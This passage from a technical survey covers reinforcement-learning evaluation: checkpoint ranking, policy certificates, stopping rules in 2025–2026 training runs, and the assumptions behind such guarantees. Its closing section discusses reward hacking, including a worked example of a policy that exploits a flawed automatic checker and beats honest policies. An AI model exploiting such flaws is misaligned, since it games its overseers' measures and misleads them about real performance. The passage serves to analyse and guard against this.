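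Ranking 20 checkpoints involves 190 pairwise comparisons. Splitting a 5% error probability equally leaves 0.026% for each, which raises the evidence needed per comparison by a factor of about 2.7. AnyRank starts from a split of this kind, but whenever a comparison is settled, it reassigns that comparison's share to those still open. Evaluators can also use simulator results to give larger shares to the comparisons that look easy. If the simulator is misleading, they need extra trials, but the bound on ranking errors still holds.

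These tests establish that one policy is better than another. That may be enough for a team deciding whether to replace a policy it already uses, but both policies could still be far from optimal.

### Certificates during training

The tests above begin once a policy is frozen, but the policy certificates of Dann and colleagues are available throughout training. Before each episode, the agent announces a bound on its policy's value gap, called the optimality certificate, and an interval for the policy's expected total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate in the run is correct. An agent could satisfy this by always announcing the widest possible interval, so the definition also limits either the sum of the optimality certificates or how many of them exceed each ε.

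The certificates are meant to let people intervene. If each episode is a patient, a doctor can take over whenever the certified outcome for the next patient is too low. A user can also end training once the optimality certificate is small enough, without having chosen ε beforehand, as with BPI-UCRL's bound. Steier likewise recommends deploying the policy once the certificate is small enough, and collecting more data if it stays large.

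In ORLC, an algorithm for finite environments, the certificate is the difference between an optimistic upper bound on V* and a lower bound on the value of the current policy, much like the bound that ends training in BPI-UCRL. The lower bound also improves exploration. The width of the confidence intervals depends on how uncertain the value of the next state is, and the difference between the bounds measures this uncertainty directly, while earlier algorithms needed a looser indirect estimate.

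If transitions are the same at every step, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order

(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) log(1/δ),

which matches the worst-case lower bound, up to logarithms, for ε below about 1/(SH). The constants are again large. In the two-step example with δ = 0.05, one term of the published formula alone keeps the certificate above 0.01 until the agent has tried the recommended first action about a million times. A large certificate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is bad, and certificates of this kind share the dependence on counts that rules out images and text.

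### How training runs ended in 2025 and 2026

Training for most working agents ends in other ways. According to the review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), practitioners often rely on fixed budgets, thresholds on a moving average of performance, and domain-specific cues. Performance in reinforcement learning can oscillate as the agent explores, so there is no general sign of convergence.

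Many reinforcement learning runs for language models have a fixed number of steps. In each step, the model writes answers to problems, receives a reward for good ones, and updates its network. *Budget Internalization* (2026) used 300 steps for each of 18 runs and evaluated both the last checkpoint and the one with the best validation accuracy. The main effect appeared at both checkpoints. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) tested its budget of 200 steps by extending training to 750 and 900 steps, which brought no lasting improvement. This check is easy to run, and it justifies the budget for that method on that task.

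Other runs end at a plateau. *Myodyssey* (2026), which trains a simulated musculoskeletal body to move, lowers the learning rate at the first plateau of a validation score and ends training at the second. It fixed this rule before the final runs, which ruled out choosing a convenient stopping point afterwards. *UniBYD* (2025) fits straight lines to the reward curve of a robot-manipulation policy over three window lengths and stops when all three slopes are below 0.0001 per epoch, but never before epoch 150. A policy improving at just under that rate would still gain almost 0.1 in reward over the next 1,000 epochs.

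A stopping rule needs patience because performance can fall before it rises. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), policies sometimes deteriorated badly for several thousand episodes and then recovered to a new best, so training stopped only after 5,000 episodes, or 50 evaluations, without improvement. But with too much patience, a rule may hardly ever trigger. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Option Hedging* (2025), only one algorithm triggered the stopping rule.

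Training for too long wastes computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run that raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81.7% to 93.0% in 50 steps and to 94.62% in 100. The next 150 steps raised it only to 94.85%, or three more correct answers out of 1,319, and the guide concludes that the run should have ended earlier.

A plateau is evidence about a training method, and V* may lie well above it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the performance of language models after an amount C of computing time with the curve

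R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting performance, A the ceiling, C_mid the computing time that yields half the possible gain, and B the steepness. With B = 1, a run achieves 90% of the gain at 9 × C_mid and 99% at 99 × C_mid. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and closely predicted its course up to 100,000, which makes the curve useful for setting budgets. But the ceiling differed between methods, and higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A team that had trained the first version until it levelled off would have stopped at least 0.09 below what the same model could achieve.

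The learning rate can also produce a plateau. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traced one to a gradually decreasing learning rate. Continuing from the plateau for 2,000 steps at a constant rate raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. Rules like the one in *Myodyssey* therefore call for caution, since the second plateau may partly reflect the lower learning rate.

Most language-model training runs seem to end before scores plateau. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that most runs under its fixed compute budgets covered only the early part of the learning curve, and *PRISM* (2026) reports scores still rising after hundreds of steps. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolated predictions were reliable up to twice the computing time in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

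Further training can also make an agent worse. When *Scaling Up RL* (2025) extended a run with unchanged settings, the run's score on programming problems dropped sharply, and progress resumed only after part of the training state was reset. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), one run collapsed after step 400 and another peaked 50 steps before its end. To guard against this, teams save checkpoints and export the one with the best held-out score, as *BuggyMLE* does. The selected checkpoint's score is then biased upwards, for the reason given above, unless they test it again on fresh problems.

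Some teams now let a model decide when to stop training. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model checks the training plots every 15 minutes and ends a run if its validation score has no realistic chance of beating the best so far. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses a vision-language model that watches the behaviour of a policy from one representative random seed. The paper audited eleven of the model's decisions to stop by checking whether at least 80% of the seeds had learned to complete the task in half of their recent episodes. Ten decisions passed, and in the eleventh only 6 of 10 seeds met the standard. In one of the cases that passed, eight seeds had completion rates of 85% to 92% and two had rates of 11% to 12%. This variation matters to someone who trains again and stops at the same point, but not to someone who deploys the very policy that the model watched.

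None of these rules bounds the gap between the policy's value and V*. A fresh test of the exported policy can still support the claim that its value is at least μ₀, and the strength of that claim depends on the test, not on the rule that ended training.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

A correct certificate can still mislead if the policy's use differs from the setting of the theorem.

**The environment must stay the same.** Suppose an agent in the two-step example has certified the policy that opens with b to within 0.01, and the probability that b leads to Y then falls from 0.9 to 0.7, as in the second environment used earlier. The policy's gap is now 0.05, but the certificate is based on data from before the change, and more of that data would only make the agent more confident in the policy. A user who monitors the policy can detect this change at 95% confidence in about 150 episodes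 from the rewards alone, or in about 20 from a record of where b leads.

Certificates can reflect some changes on their own. Dann and colleagues simulated an environment whose rewards depended on an observed context, such as a customer's background, and changed the mix of contexts after two million episodes. The value gap and the certificates both jumped, and their correlation over the run was 0.94. This worked because the agent could see each context and the rule linking contexts to rewards stayed the same. If that rule had changed, the certificates would not have given such a warning.

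**The start states must be the same.** A certificate covers a policy's average performance from the start state, or distribution over start states, it was computed for. If a new distribution makes no start state more than c times as likely as before, the gap grows to at most cε, since no state has a negative gap. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for c = 2. If a state that came up in 1% of episodes becomes the only one, c is 100 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In STEP, a robot's policy for cleaning up spills succeeded in 80% of trials with the kind of towel and mug it had seen in training, and in 28% with a different towel and mug.

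**Certificates cover only the expected return.** A policy that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise get the same certificate. Dann and colleagues leave certificates that account for the variability of the reward, such as the average over the worst outcomes, to future work. Rollouts are more flexible because the user can count any event in them. If a serious failure does not occur in 600 test episodes, its probability is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

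**The reward must measure what the user wants.** Training can raise a reward for reasons that matter little to the user. *Wnuan* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about a company's internal knowledge and reports a rise of 0.238 in the validation reward. Accuracy contributed 0.118, answer quality 0.042 and correct formatting 0.079, so about half the improvement came from something other than more correct answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the run that raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 also raised the share of answers with the required formatting tags from 0.108 to 0.983.

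A policy can also earn reward in ways its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tracks how often this happens at successive checkpoints, always including the one with the highest reward. That checkpoint is the right one to inspect because a reward-based selection rule would export it.

A stronger guarantee can make things worse when the score is flawed. Suppose an automatic checker scores a policy's work, honest policies can reach at most 0.90, and a policy that exploits a flaw in the checker scores 1.00. V* is then 1.00, and every honest policy has a gap of at least 0.10. An algorithm that is PAC with ε = 0.05 must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy that exploits the flaw. A threshold of 0.85 would admit honest policies as well as those that exploit the flaw. To exclude the latter, the user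 has to look at what the policy does.
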